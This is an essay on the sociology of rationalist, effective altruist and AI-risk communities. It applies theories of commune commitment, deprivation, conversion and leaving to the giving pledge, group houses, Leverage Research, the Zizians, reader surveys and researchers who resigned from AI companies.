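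Suppose, for example, that each member of a ten-person group receives a benefit equal to three times the group's average effort. Five members each put in one unit of effort, at a cost to themselves of 1, and five put in none. The average effort is 0.5, so everyone receives 1.5, and the workers are left with 0.5 after their costs. The group then adopts a pointless rule that costs each worker 0.5 and each idler 3. The idlers leave, the average effort rises to 1, and each worker is left with

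3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5

The rule has tripled what the workers gain from belonging. Strictness also has a limit, because a rule that took 2 from each worker would leave them with nothing.

Iannaccone's explanation needs no religious motive, and he extended it to fraternities, political parties, work groups and families. A closely related theory, *costly signalling*, holds that a demanding requirement shows who is sincere, because an insincere person would not bother to meet it. Members who trust each other's sincerity should cooperate better, and their group should last longer. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003), the best test of this theory, used records of the taboos and rituals that 83 American communes imposed in the nineteenth century. Religious communes with costlier requirements lasted longer, but costly requirements did not predict survival in the secular ones.

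Bader and colleagues report an idea from Stark and Bainbridge that may explain the difference. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so daily life can disappoint them without disproving that belief. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now, so they can tell whether they are getting it.

The AI communities fit neither description neatly. They are secular in that they expect the catastrophe or golden age in this world, but most of the reward for their efforts lies in the future. A researcher who gives up a good salary to prevent human extinction will not decide after a dull year that the sacrifice was pointless. Costly demands might therefore bind AI groups better than they bound secular communes, at least until the dates members expect begin to pass. This is a conjecture, since Sosis and Bressler studied groups whose members shared farms and workshops,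 while most people who worry about AI share only an interest.

### Seven practices in rationalist and EA life

Kanter's scheme is still useful for sorting the practices of rationalists and effective altruists. The giving pledge and the deliberate choice of a high-impact career come from effective altruism, while the workshops and the winter solstice event are rationalist. Many people in both communities do none of these things.

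| Practice | Nearest mechanism | Evidence that it binds | Evidence that it doesn't | Ordinary equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledging 10% of income | Sacrifice | It is large and lasts for decades | The money goes to charities, and people who stop forfeit nothing | Tithing |
| Changing career | Investment | Years of training and contacts are hard to replace | Programmers and policy analysts can find work elsewhere | Medicine or the clergy |
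| Sharing a house | Communion, sometimes renunciation | Friendship, rent and beliefs depend on the same people | Residents can keep outside jobs and friends | Student houses |
| Rationality workshops | Communion, with a little mortification | Participants discuss personal problems together | The sessions are short and people go home | Professional training courses |
| Winter solstice event | Communion and transcendence | People sing and reflect together on humanity's future | It happens once a year and anyone can skip it | Carol services |
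| Private vocabulary | Renunciation, weakly | It makes conversation with outsiders harder | Members explain the terms in public | Legal or medical jargon |
| Public confession of error | Mortification | Members expose their mistakes to the group | They usually confess a wrong claim, not a personal fault | Hospital reviews of deaths |

The pledge looks most like a practice from the nineteenth century. Giving What We Can, the EA organisation that runs it, asks people to give at least a tenth of their income until they retire. On a constant salary of $60,000, someone who kept the pledge for 40 years would give away at least $240,000. That is a considerable sacrifice but not an investment in Kanter's sense. A member who signed over a farm to a commune might lose it by leaving, whereas a donor who leaves EA loses no more than one who stays. The pledge is also a weak signal of sincerity because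 it relies on people's honesty, so someone could sign it and give nothing. Donors could still feel bound by what they have already given.

A career change creates a stronger tie because some of what people gain from it is less useful elsewhere. A machine-learning engineer can take a job outside the field, but contacts at AI safety charities and a reputation for work on risks that other employers doubt are worth less there. However, some peak oil believers also changed occupation, although most people in that movement had never met another believer. People can therefore make large sacrifices out of conviction, without group pressure.

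The solstice and the vocabulary are less demanding practices. Each December, rationalists in several cities gather for songs and speeches, and the organisers darken the room before bringing back the light. Participants may feel part of a long human story, which Kanter would recognise as transcendence, but the evening does not give a leader any control over them. The vocabulary can carry feeling as well as information. Mike Blume, an early rationalist, recalled telling himself on tired mornings that "the lightcone depends on me getting out of bed". *Lightcone* is a physics term that rationalists use for the entire future of the observable universe.

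Confession of error is the practice outsiders could most easily misread. Confession in a commune exposed the person to the group's judgment, whereas MIRI and the AI Futures Project exposed only a claim when they admitted that a research programme or a model had failed. Members of these communities tend to respect such admissions, which gives them a reason to confess and may encourage conformity to the group's style. The admissions also give outsiders material to use against the group, which no organisation trying to control its members would want.

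Kanter's contrast between two kinds of modern commune suggests why EA might keep members without isolating them. *Commitment and Community*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's summary of her book, explains that *retreat* communes drew people who wanted to escape society but did not necessarily agree on how to live together, and these communes tended to fail. *Service* communes stayed connected to society, tried to improve it, chose their members and projects carefully, and kept members much longer. EA is closer to the service type. The difference in how long members stayed may reflect the people as much as the structure, since someone who joins to escape may be quicker to leave.

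### What a committed profession also does

Medicine has nearly all the features in the table. Students give up years of income, learn a private language, often share houses, and later discuss their mistakes in front of colleagues. A student political movement has songs, slogans, crowded houses and people who abandon their degrees for the cause. Alcoholics Anonymous uses some of the same methods. *Taking the Pledge* (1987) describes its members as moving down a funnel, with the organisation asking for more as they become more invested. An effective altruist who starts by reading, joins a local group, then takes a pledge and changes career is moving down a similar funnel.

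The resemblance makes the individual practices poor evidence that a group is a sect or a "cult". On his podcast Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg guesses that people associate between five and ten traits with cults and start to find a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of them. He thinks the rationality community obviously has one, strongly held beliefs that differ from those of the surrounding society. Counting traits has the fault that Andelson found in Kanter's work, because it gives an annual solstice celebration the same weight as a ban on outside friends.

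Rationalist and effective altruist communities differ from a profession such as medicine in their stakes and in how much of a member's life one network can supply. A doctor who leaves medicine does not normally believe that this makes human extinction more likely, as someone who leaves AI safety work might. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a rationalist can find a job, a room, friends, romantic partners, a therapist and a world view among people who all know each other, which few hospitals offer a young doctor. This overlap is common in armies and monasteries, where it binds people strongly. Some rationalists have it, but many others know the community mainly as a website.

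### Benton House and Leverage Research

A few small groups went much further than the practices in the table. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan's essay in Asterisk, counts "perhaps half a dozen" that developed very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Brennan is a rationalist and spoke to ten people associated with such groups, including Brennan's former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties produced unusually frank interviews, but they also make the essay an insider's account, and its accusations are not court findings.

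Benton House, the first rationalist group house, shows that close living and high ideals need not end badly. Blume, a member, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and believed he was helping to save the future. Brennan credits the community with helping him learn useful skills, become less depressed and find a more stable life. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. In Kanter's terms, the house offered him communion and transcendence without cutting him off from the outside world, though Blume thought nobody could keep up such intensity forever.

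Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, began with an ambitious theory of psychology. Its staff believed they could solve a person's problems by diagramming that person's mental processes. They also practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan gives the example of someone who reports not loving a partner and then ends the relationship, although the report reflected only a moment of irritation. Belief reporting is much closer to Kanter's mortification than admitting a bad forecast is, because it opens a person's inner life to judgement.

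Researchers lived together and typically socialised and dated within the organisation. It provided meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after them when the psychological sessions caused a crisis. Brennan thinks this began innocently, as a way to save money, but it left some people helpless when they moved out. Research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups could not correct the others.

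Staff at Leverage first used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that they thought could pass between people, and many came to believe that the occult had real power. Even deciding who should buy groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. The group eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

Five of Kanter's six mechanisms appear in this account of Leverage: shared living, few outside ties, intrusive confession, a heroic purpose, and the loss of a job and a home for researchers who left. By Kanter's reasoning, these should have held the group together, and they probably did keep people there longer than was good for them. But members' willingness to stay did not resolve their dispute about demons.

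Leverage also doesn't fit the usual picture of a charismatic leader and his victims. Brennan's interviewees blamed no single wrongdoer, and one trainer who ran exhausting six-hour sessions was losing sleep to panic attacks caused by her own sessions. The leader mattered far more in Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan reports a rape allegation against him and writes that when a follower objected to his behaviour, he asked several others for their opinion and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

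### The Zizians

The Zizians, as outsiders call them, are a group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around a blogger known as Ziz. Brennan's essay attributes to members a sword attack on a landlord and a gunfight with police. It also connects the group with six violent deaths, though that connection does not establish who is criminally responsible. It describes the killing of Curtis Lind, the main witness in a case against several members, as an alleged murder.

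Brennan argues that the Zizians acted on an obscure version of *decision theory*, the study of how to choose rationally, which held that a person should always escalate when threatened. The Zizians had defended this theory for years before the violence. Many academics instead treat a violent group's beliefs as secondary to isolation, sleep deprivation and manipulation. But the man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with Ziz before his arrest beyond reading her blog, so she had little opportunity to coerce him.

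This is a reason to take the doctrine seriously as a cause, but it doesn't rule out that a doctrine of retaliation attracts people already inclined to violence. Brennan also admits that the group has no former members to interview and that any account of its internal life is speculative, which makes it hard to be as certain about the group's motives as Brennan is in the essay.

The Zizians appear to have broken off contact with old friends, and several people told Brennan that the main sign of joining was disappearing from the internet for months. No practice in the table resembles this. Giving to charity or attending a solstice does not require members to cut off their friends. The Zizians are linked to ordinary rationalist life through ideas, since members of the wider community also discuss decision theory and admire people who act on their conclusions.

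### Why such groups formed, and the warnings against them

Brennan's explanation starts with Yudkowsky's Sequences, which imply that people who learn an art of thinking better can solve their own problems and help shape humanity's future. Some newcomers arrive hoping for an authority who will perfect them and give them a part in a grand plan, and are disappointed to meet ordinary people. Those who are poor, mentally ill or estranged from their families have the most to gain from a group that promises more, and are the least able to leave it. Brennan credits Yudkowsky with showing little interest in running such a group and with surrounding himself with people who disagree with him.

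Rationalists admire two virtues that add to the danger. *Taking ideas seriously* means acting on everything a belief implies, and *agency* means pursuing goals even by unusual methods. Most people who reach an alarming conclusion by a long argument do nothing about it, which protects them when the argument is wrong. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that rationalists who reject the usual experts often "outsource their thinking to others" anyway.

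Brennan thinks fear of AI makes this worse, because nothing else seems to matter compared with extinction, and most people lack the skills to work on preventing it. Some join any project that seems to help, or spend hours trying to fix the psychological faults they think hold them back. One interviewee familiar with the Zizians thought the stakes made every action seem meaningful, which could also make people obsess over whether they were bad. Climate or nuclear activists could feel the same, so it would be useful to know how often their movements produce groups like Leverage. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Testing this would require counting the good groups as well as the half a dozen bad ones, and comparing rationalists with other subcultures.

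The groups that went wrong spent much of their time in long, tense conversations about their members' psychology, while those that stayed healthy were usually doing something whose success they could observe. At Leverage, a team that worked on a cryptocurrency was among the more functional. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs the workshops, is a partial exception because it also deals in psychology, but it tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help. People may remember the conversations in a failed group as worse than they were, but the pattern fits events at Leverage, where no outside evidence could disprove a theory of demons.

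Writing from within the community, Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends who aren't rationalists, and to distrust long chains of reasoning that justify hurting someone. The essay also asks rationalists not to treat people as failures for being unable to work in AI safety, and not to shun members of a troubled group. Leverage's staff, for example, ended up defending their employer at parties instead of making small talk, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

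## Deprivation and social strain as explanations of who believes

Brennan thought that rationalists who were poor, mentally ill or estranged from their families had the most to gain from a group like Leverage. For much of the twentieth century, historians and sociologists explained millenarian movements similarly, arguing that people who have lost out in the present world, or feel that they have, are the readiest to expect its end. Surveys of the AI communities can test this idea because they record readers' backgrounds as well as their views.

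### Poverty, expectations and disaster

Cohn's medieval millenarians came mostly from the uprooted poor, such as unskilled labourers and beggars in the growing towns, who had lost the protection of village, family and guild. Talmon's *Millenarism* argues more generally that movements tend to grow out of "multiple deprivation", a combination of poverty, low status and powerlessness, and that people at the bottom on every count like the idea that the last will be first. Plagues, droughts and wars often set off an outbreak. In 1974 the political scientist Michael Barkun centred his theory on disaster, arguing that repeated disasters destroy the surroundings that had made people's ordinary beliefs credible.

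Poverty alone does not fully explain millenarian belief. In parts of New Guinea, people who had never met Europeans became restless after hearing about them, although their lives had hardly changed. In 1962 the anthropologist David Aberle therefore proposed *relative deprivation*, which EBSCO's *Relative deprivation theory* describes as a gap between what people think they can legitimately expect and what they get. By this definition, people can feel more deprived while getting richer, if their expectations rise faster than their incomes.

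The sociologist Charles Glock complained that earlier theories treated deprivation almost entirely as a matter of money. According to *Deprivation Theory* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, he distinguished five kinds of deprivation and matched each to a type of religious group. He thought the kind of deprivation would also help predict how the group would develop.

| Kind of deprivation | What people lack | Group it produces |
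|---|---|---|
| Economic | Income | Sect, in high tension with society |
| Social | Prestige or power | Church, at ease with society |
| Organismic | Physical or mental health | Healing movement |
| Ethical | A society that lives up to their ideals | Reform movement |
| Psychic | A system of values that makes sense of life | "Cult", now usually called a new religious movement |

Neil Smelser's 1962 general theory of crowds and movements gave deprivation a smaller role. He argued that *structural strain*, his term for conflicts and gaps in how a society works, leads to a movement only if other conditions also hold, including a shared belief about the cause, an event that triggers action and people who organise it.

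### Why the theory lost favour

Deprivation is much more common than membership in millenarian movements, so most deprived people never join one, even if deprivation makes joining much more likely. Suppose 30% of a population feels deprived, one person in 10,000 joins a movement, and 60% of those who join feel deprived. Then one in 5,000 deprived people joins, compared with one in 17,500 of the others. Deprived people are three and a half times as likely to join, but 4,999 of every 5,000 do not.

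Prosperous millenarians are another problem for deprivation theory. Godfrey (2015), in *You Don’t Have to be Deprived, Suffering or Alienated*, cites ten historical cases that the biblical scholar Stephen Cook collected. Talmon accepted the theory as a rough rule but also knew of several such cases, including the affluent Catholic Apostolic Church in Victorian England.

Talmon's best case is the following of Sabbatai Zevi, a Jewish mystic from Smyrna who proclaimed himself Messiah in 1648. The movement was just as strong, and sometimes stronger, in countries where Jews lived in comparative peace, and wealthy merchants offered Zevi their whole fortunes. Historians had attributed the movement to massacres in Poland shortly before it, but Talmon gives more weight to the teachings of Isaac Luria, which had spread through Jewish communities over the previous century and led people to expect the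 Messiah soon. Her comparison of places that had suffered with places that had not is much better evidence than a list of rich believers.

The most precise figures are for the early Seventh-day Adventists. In *Millenarians and Money*, Graybill used a list of subscribers to their newspaper. He found 100 of the 632 names in the 1860 census and ranked each household's property against its neighbours'. Fifty-eight were above the local median. If Adventists had been typical of their neighbours, about 50 would have been, give or take five. The result does not prove that they were richer, but it makes it very unlikely that most were poor. Only five heads of household were labourers, compared with 31% of workers in Michigan, where most of the sample lived. Poor families moved more often and were harder to trace, which could have skewed the sample. Graybill found no sign of this, though one of his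 two checks rested on seven people. He also worked for the body that looks after the papers of Ellen White, the church's prophet, so he may have had an interest in the result.

The same church later attracted Aymara villagers in Peru who had been losing land to their neighbours. The villagers seem to have been more interested in its schools and clinics than in the Second Coming, which is another reason not to infer people's circumstances from the doctrine of the church they join.

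Graybill did find that Adventists suffered one form of deprivation, but only after they joined. Neighbours ridiculed them, and some employers refused to hire people who would not work on Saturdays. A researcher who had interviewed only members would have found that they felt slighted, and might have concluded that this was why they joined.

Researchers often made the mistake of inferring that people were deprived from the fact that they had joined a movement. Glock's wider list of deprivations made this easier, since hardly anyone is content with their income, standing, health, society and values all at once. Walker and Smith's *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* calls relative deprivation "seductive" as an explanation after the event, and reports that many direct tests of it were less successful. It also says that reviews by McPhail in 1971 and by Gurney and Tierney in 1982 helped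 to discredit the idea among social movement researchers. One objection was that frustrated people may blame themselves and do nothing. Researchers turned instead to *resource mobilisation*, the study of how organisers find money and recruit through existing associations. Some psychologists have since defended relative deprivation, attributing the mixed results to poor measurement.

Scholars of religion raised similar doubts. *Dépossession et besoins à l'origine des groupes religieux* (1971) argued that deprivation explains neither how religious groups begin nor how they survive. Friends and relatives bring in many recruits, and the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls deprivation theory's neglect of social networks a serious defect. It credits Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge with keeping what was useful in the theory by making deprivation one part of a broader theory in 1987.

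### A profile of the readers

If economic deprivation led people to worry about AI, the communities should be poorer, less educated or more often out of work than the people around them. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, with respondents to a large survey of American adults. The table adds results from a 2023 survey of LessWrong readers, which had 558 responses.

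| | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | LessWrong readers, 2023 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 38 | 31 | 50 |
| Male | 88% | 89% | 45% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 88% | 70% | 36% |
| Students | 11% | 26% | 3% |
| Unemployed, as a share of those working or unemployed | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| Married | 44% | 20% | 41% |
| Atheist, agnostic or no religion | 77% | 91% | 27% |

Readers of Astral Codex Ten are far better educated than the public, with half holding a graduate or professional degree, and they are slightly less likely to be unemployed. Only LessWrong's 12% unemployment rate hints at hardship, and it comes from 45 unemployed people in a much younger group. Astral Codex Ten's readers also don't look like the isolated people Talmon thought most susceptible, since they are married about as often as other Americans.

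Income is harder to compare. The blog's survey asked readers what they earn, but the American figures used for comparison showed nobody earning more than $200,000, which made the comparison's writer suspicious of them. The survey also includes people outside the United States, and the writer, a self-described novice, relied heavily on AI-written code. The comparison's simple percentages are less prone to error than its attempt to match two scales of political opinion, which went so badly that the writer disowned the chart.

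Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that roughly 1,850 people answered the 2024 EA Survey. The survey's demographic results are similar but less extreme. About 69% were men, the median age was 31, and many had attended leading universities. A growing share planned to do good mainly by *earning to give*, taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, which is an unlikely strategy for poor people. Graybill noticed something similar among the Adventists, who believed that Christ was waiting for them to improve themselves and worked hard on their farms as well as their spiritual lives. In both cases the belief may have encouraged people to earn more, so their present income is a poor guide to what they lacked when they joined.

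The researchers whom AI Impacts surveys fit the economic deprivation theory no better. AI Impacts selects them for having published at leading AI venues, which usually takes years of specialist training. This selection rule leaves out nearly everyone who is poor or badly educated, whatever they think of AI, so the sample can't be used to test the theory.

A larger problem with all these surveys is that readers are not necessarily believers. Among the blog's readers, 17% were extremely worried about existential risk from AI and 26% were somewhat worried, but 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. A profile of the whole readership therefore mostly shows who enjoys long essays. A better test would compare worried readers with unworried ones, and the data are already public. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* offers a free download of the answers from 5,500 of the 5,975 participants.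 If worried readers were poorer or more often out of work than unworried readers of the same age, economic deprivation would be worth reconsidering as an explanation.

### What might explain worry among comfortable people

Of Glock's remaining kinds of deprivation, ethical deprivation seems to fit effective altruists best, since they think society neglects people it could easily help. But this describes almost any reform movement, so it can't explain why these people joined this one. The explanations below are more specific, so evidence could show that they are wrong.

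*Status frustration* is the explanation closest to the classic theory. Talmon reports that members of a "frustrated secondary elite" often led millenarian movements. Many medieval leaders were lower clergy who had turned against the Church, such as Thomas Müntzer, the German preacher who joined the peasants' revolt. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who built a field outside the universities, resembles them a little. The readers on average do not, because so many have the qualifications that society rewards, though a person with a doctorate can still feel overlooked. The Adventist evidence shows that frustration has to be measured before people join. The explanation would fail if readers who later became worried had started with jobs and prospects as good as those of similar readers who did not become worried. If it is right, worry should also ease as recognition grows. MIRI's leaders have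 grown more pessimistic over the same years that politicians began asking for their advice, which is mild evidence against the explanation.

*Loss of meaning* is what Glock called psychic deprivation. About 60% of the LessWrong respondents grew up in families that believed in God, but only about 6% described themselves as theists. Fear of AI might have restored meaning for former believers by giving them a part in a struggle over humanity's future. Even members who predict that everyone will die can find purpose in trying to prevent it.

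If atheists worried more than religious readers, that would be only weak evidence that losing religion causes the worry. A simpler explanation is that people who trust God to preserve humanity have less reason to fear that a machine will end it. It would be more useful to compare atheists who were raised in a religion with atheists who were not. If the two groups were equally worried, the loss of religion would not be the cause.

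*Insecurity about the value of one's own skills* has become a more plausible explanation as AI has learned to program. More than half of the LessWrong respondents worked in computing or studied it. A person whose income and self-respect come from writing code might experience a threat to the profession as a threat to the species. This can't explain how the community began, since Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI in the early 2000s, when programmers had no reason to think a machine would replace them. It might explain why some people joined after ChatGPT. If so, worry should have risen more among programmers than among readers whose work AI can't yet do. The idea would be wrong if worry rose equally in both groups, or if programmers who feared for their jobs were no more afraid of extinction than other programmers.

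*Proximity to the technology* is an explanation that involves no deprivation. People who work with AI see its progress early and hear the arguments about its dangers from colleagues. Among the LessWrong respondents, 16% worked in AI or studied it, far more than in the general population. But causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI often choose to work on it. A fair test would follow programmers whose employers moved them to AI projects for ordinary business reasons. Proximity would not be the explanation if they became no more worried than colleagues who stayed. If they did become more worried, the test would not show whether they had learned something about AI or adopted their new colleagues' opinions.

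### Worry among people who belong to no group

The last column of the table comes from the 2024 General Social Survey, in which about 1,500 Americans answered a question about whether AI would take over many jobs. Of these, 40% were somewhat worried, 28% were extremely worried, and 15% had little or no worry. The blog's readers were asked about existential risk instead, so the two surveys don't show that the public is more frightened of AI than the readers, although it seemed that way.

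The theories of Cohn, Aberle and Glock are about why a few people join an unusual movement and change their lives for it. They are poorly suited to explaining an opinion that two-thirds of a country shares and that people can hold without giving anything up. A better account of public worry would start with people's own jobs, what they have read or seen about AI, and how far they trust the companies that make it.

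The published comparison doesn't break down the public's figures by income or education, but the General Social Survey records both, so anyone with its data could do this. If deprivation drives public worry, the poorest and least educated should be the most worried. If people are instead judging the risk to their own work, office staff whose tasks AI can already do should worry more than lower-paid cleaners or builders. Even a strong link between low income and fear for jobs would not explain why a well-paid programmer expects extinction, unless the same people answered both questions and those who feared more for their jobs also feared extinction more.

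## How people enter and leave AI risk communities

Most people who worry about AI never join a group because of it, so worry alone doesn't explain why people join. Sociologists looking for what else leads people to join have often started with the model in *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), which was based on one small millenarian group.

### Seven steps into a millenarian group

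The group expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised its name, but later scholars identify it as the first American branch of the Unification Church, the followers of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. A missionary whom they call Miss Lee brought the message to the Pacific Northwest in 1959. The two sociologists relied on participant observation in 1962 and 1963, and on interviews with converts, their relatives and people who had lost interest. They had complete information on 15 of the 21 converts, and all 15 met seven conditions:

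1. *Tension*: they felt a lasting and acute gap between their lives and their hopes.
2. *A religious perspective*: they looked for religious answers, not psychiatric or political ones.
3. *Seeking*: they had found ordinary churches empty and saw themselves as still searching.
4. *A turning point*: they met the group when a job, a degree or a stay in one place had just ended or was about to end.
5. *A bond inside the group*: they became friends with a member, or already were.
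6. *Weak bonds outside it*: nobody close to them was in a position to object.
7. *Intensive interaction*: they spent time with members every day.

Lofland and Stark held that the first six conditions produce a *verbal convert*, who sincerely professes the belief but does little about it. The seventh produces a *total convert*, who gives time, money and labour. Miss Lee's first recruits professed belief for many months, and began to act on it after she moved into the house that two of them shared, a short walk from the others.

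Friendship often came before belief. Miss Lee recalled that she already felt at home among Moon's followers in Korea while she still "could not agree with the message intellectually". Her first American convert, Bertha, was friends with two neighbours who also joined, and then one neighbour's husband joined, followed by his workmate. Ties outside the group could also keep people from joining. A newly married student who was close to joining gave it up for his wife, although he took months to stop believing that the message was probably true.

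In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted to a sacred scroll. David Snow took part for a year and a half as a nominal convert, and not everyone he met knew he was a researcher. He and Cynthia Phillips also coded 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper.

The members reported an average of three personal problems from before they joined, but this is doubtful evidence for the first condition. Surveys had found that ordinary Americans had plenty of problems too, and many converts had noticed theirs only after they began chanting. One man said he had thought he was "pretty cool" and now saw that he had been "a total loser". Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion can create the remembered tension, because a new belief gives people a new way to describe their past.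 Reported turning points are doubtful for the same reason. Only 22% had been looking for religious answers beforehand, and members kept their outside friends, whom the movement regarded as future recruits.

Snow and Phillips found only two of the seven conditions indispensable, bonds with members and intensive interaction. Friends or relatives had recruited 82% of the members whose testimonies gave enough detail to show this. Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies and reached the same conclusion about the two conditions.

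The finding about friends lacks a comparison group, a weakness Snow and Phillips had criticised in the evidence about tension. If 5% of the people who might have joined knew a member, those who knew one were about 87 times as likely to join as those who didn't. If 60% knew a member, they were only three times as likely. We can't tell from the 82% figure which is closer to the truth. It is still better evidence than the figures on tension, since people are less likely to misremember who first took them to a meeting than how unhappy they used to be.

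Snow and Phillips report that Lofland at first called the model "universal". According to Breschel, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Lofland later said he had meant it only as an example of how to build a model for one movement.

### How people first meet effective altruism

The best evidence on entry concerns effective altruism (EA) as a whole, only part of which works on AI. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of EA from someone they knew, 13.5% from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post. In the 2024 EA Survey, 17.9% had first heard of it from someone they knew.

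| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu converts | EA and AI risk communities |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | About three problems each, some noticed only afterwards | Nobody recorded it before people joined |
| Matching perspective | 22% looked for religious answers | Probably common, since many arrive through books and blogs that apply reasoning to moral questions |
| Seeking | 22% at most | Some people search for a worthwhile career and find 80,000 Hours |
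| Turning point | 72% mentioned an event such as losing a job | Many are students choosing a career |
| Bond with a member | Friends or relatives recruited 82% | 45% said in 2024 that personal contact had helped them get involved |
| Weak outside bonds | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, except perhaps in a few small groups |
| Intensive interaction | Necessary | Common among the most engaged |

The percentages for bonds aren't strictly comparable, because people hear about a movement before they join it. Even so, reading seems to matter much more here than it did in Nichiren Shoshu. In 2014, 39.1% of respondents had discovered EA through LessWrong, a website people can read for years without meeting anyone. By 2024, LessWrong's share had fallen below 10%, while 80,000 Hours had grown from a minor source into one of the two largest.

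Personal ties become more important as people get more involved. In the 2024 survey, 60.9% of highly engaged respondents said that personal contact had helped them get involved, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. The figures were 40.5% and 19% for local and university groups, and 24.9% and 3.3% for the EA Global conferences. The gap was small for 80,000 Hours, whose articles people can read alone (62.1% and 55.8%). This pattern resembles the difference between verbal and total converts. But part of the gap must arise because people who are already committed go to more conferences and make more friends there.

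Fellowships that train alignment researchers come closest to Lofland and Stark's seventh condition. They put newcomers among committed people for months, often just after university, which is also a turning point. The comparison is limited because fellows know what they are applying for, whereas Moon's early American followers recruited people by posing as fellow seekers at other groups' religious meetings.

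Conversion stories are harder to use. Blume, who was unhappy and out of work when he joined the rationalists, fits the conditions of tension and a turning point. Other rationalists may have been happy and in good jobs when they joined, and nobody has collected enough accounts to say which is typical. McKinnon, writing about religious conversion, notes that people rework their life stories more or less continuously and that conversion makes them do so more sharply. The AI communities are unusual in that many members wrote online for years before they began to worry, so a researcher could compare what they now remember with what they posted at the time.

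Snow and Machalek (1983) warn against treating membership as proof of conversion, since people belong to the same group in different ways and with different degrees of commitment. Someone can work at an AI safety organisation because the problems are interesting, and a person who is terrified of AI may not belong to any group.

### Argument or friendship

Members of AI risk communities say that people join because they read the arguments and find them convincing. Lofland and Stark say that conversion means "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Both can be true of one person, since a friend may supply the argument, and trusting a knowledgeable friend is often reasonable. Evidence that social ties matter would not show that the belief is false, since medical students also learn most of what they believe from people they like and respect.

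One way to tell whether arguments or friendships draw people in is to check which came first. People drawn in by arguments should start to worry about AI before they know anyone in the community, while those drawn in by friendships should start to worry after making friends there, as happened with Miss Lee. Old forum posts and conference records could show when each happened for many people.

People are also likely to differ in what changes their minds. Someone persuaded by the idea of a sudden leap in AI ability will probably worry less if that idea loses support, whatever their friends think, while someone who joined through friends will probably change their mind when the friends do. Both kinds of influence affect even careful forecasters. Lifland changed his forecast dates because of the people he spent time with, and Kokotajlo changed his because of an argument.

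The strongest test would use a fellowship with more good applicants than places. The organisers could choose among equally qualified applicants by lottery and give the others the same reading list. Both groups would have the same motivation and the same arguments, but only the fellows would spend months with committed people. If the fellows were much more worried about AI two years later, interaction would explain the difference. If the two groups were equally worried, the arguments or the applicants' earlier views would be enough to explain their worry.

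Lofland and Stark thought people joined Moon's group because its members were present and able to befriend them, not because it had any special appeal. A similar explanation might apply to EA, which presents newcomers with several causes, including global health, animal welfare and AI. If the cause people choose depends strongly on who happens to run their local group, the arguments for each cause affect that choice less than its supporters think.

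### Three ways of leaving

In *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, described how people give up a role that had been central to their lives. She interviewed 185 people, including former nuns, doctors and convicts, and identified four stages. The person has doubts, looks at alternatives, reaches a turning point that makes the decision public, and builds an identity as an "ex". Other people's memories of the old role still affect this new identity.

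David Bromley, a sociologist of religion, asked in 1998 why some people who leave are ignored and others become famous. He thought this depended largely on how much the surrounding society trusted the organisation, and he distinguished three roles:

- A *defector* leaves a trusted organisation, which handles the departure privately. The leaver usually accepts some of the blame and says little.
- A *whistleblower* leaves an organisation that outsiders already monitor, and gives them evidence of particular wrongdoing.
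- An *apostate* leaves an organisation that many people consider dangerous, joins its organised opponents, and often tells a story of deception and escape.

People who stop believing in AI catastrophe are the hardest to find, because a reader who decides the danger is exaggerated has nothing to resign from and may not notice a turning point. If these people count as having left at all, most are presumably defectors in Bromley's sense.

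Other people leave the community but keep the belief. Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, mentions people who withdraw from the community but continue doing work that fits EA's aims. Neither Ebaugh's nor Bromley's account fits them well, because they have dropped a social identity but may still see the same colleagues every day if they work on AI safety.

Kokotajlo and Coxon left companies because of the belief. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, later explaining that he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. This loss of trust fits Ebaugh's first stage. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After reporters exposed the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares. That June he helped to publish an open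 letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk, which makes him similar to Bromley's whistleblower. He also has the identity of an "ex". Headlines in 2026 still called him a former OpenAI researcher, and some of his authority as a forecaster comes from that.

Coxon, who was 27 when he left Anthropic in September 2026, resigned more abruptly, at least as outsiders saw it. In a post that Aleteia quotes, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He also claimed that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear". This contradicts Wennerberg's impression that safety researchers refuse to feel their own fears, but it is one person's report of private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

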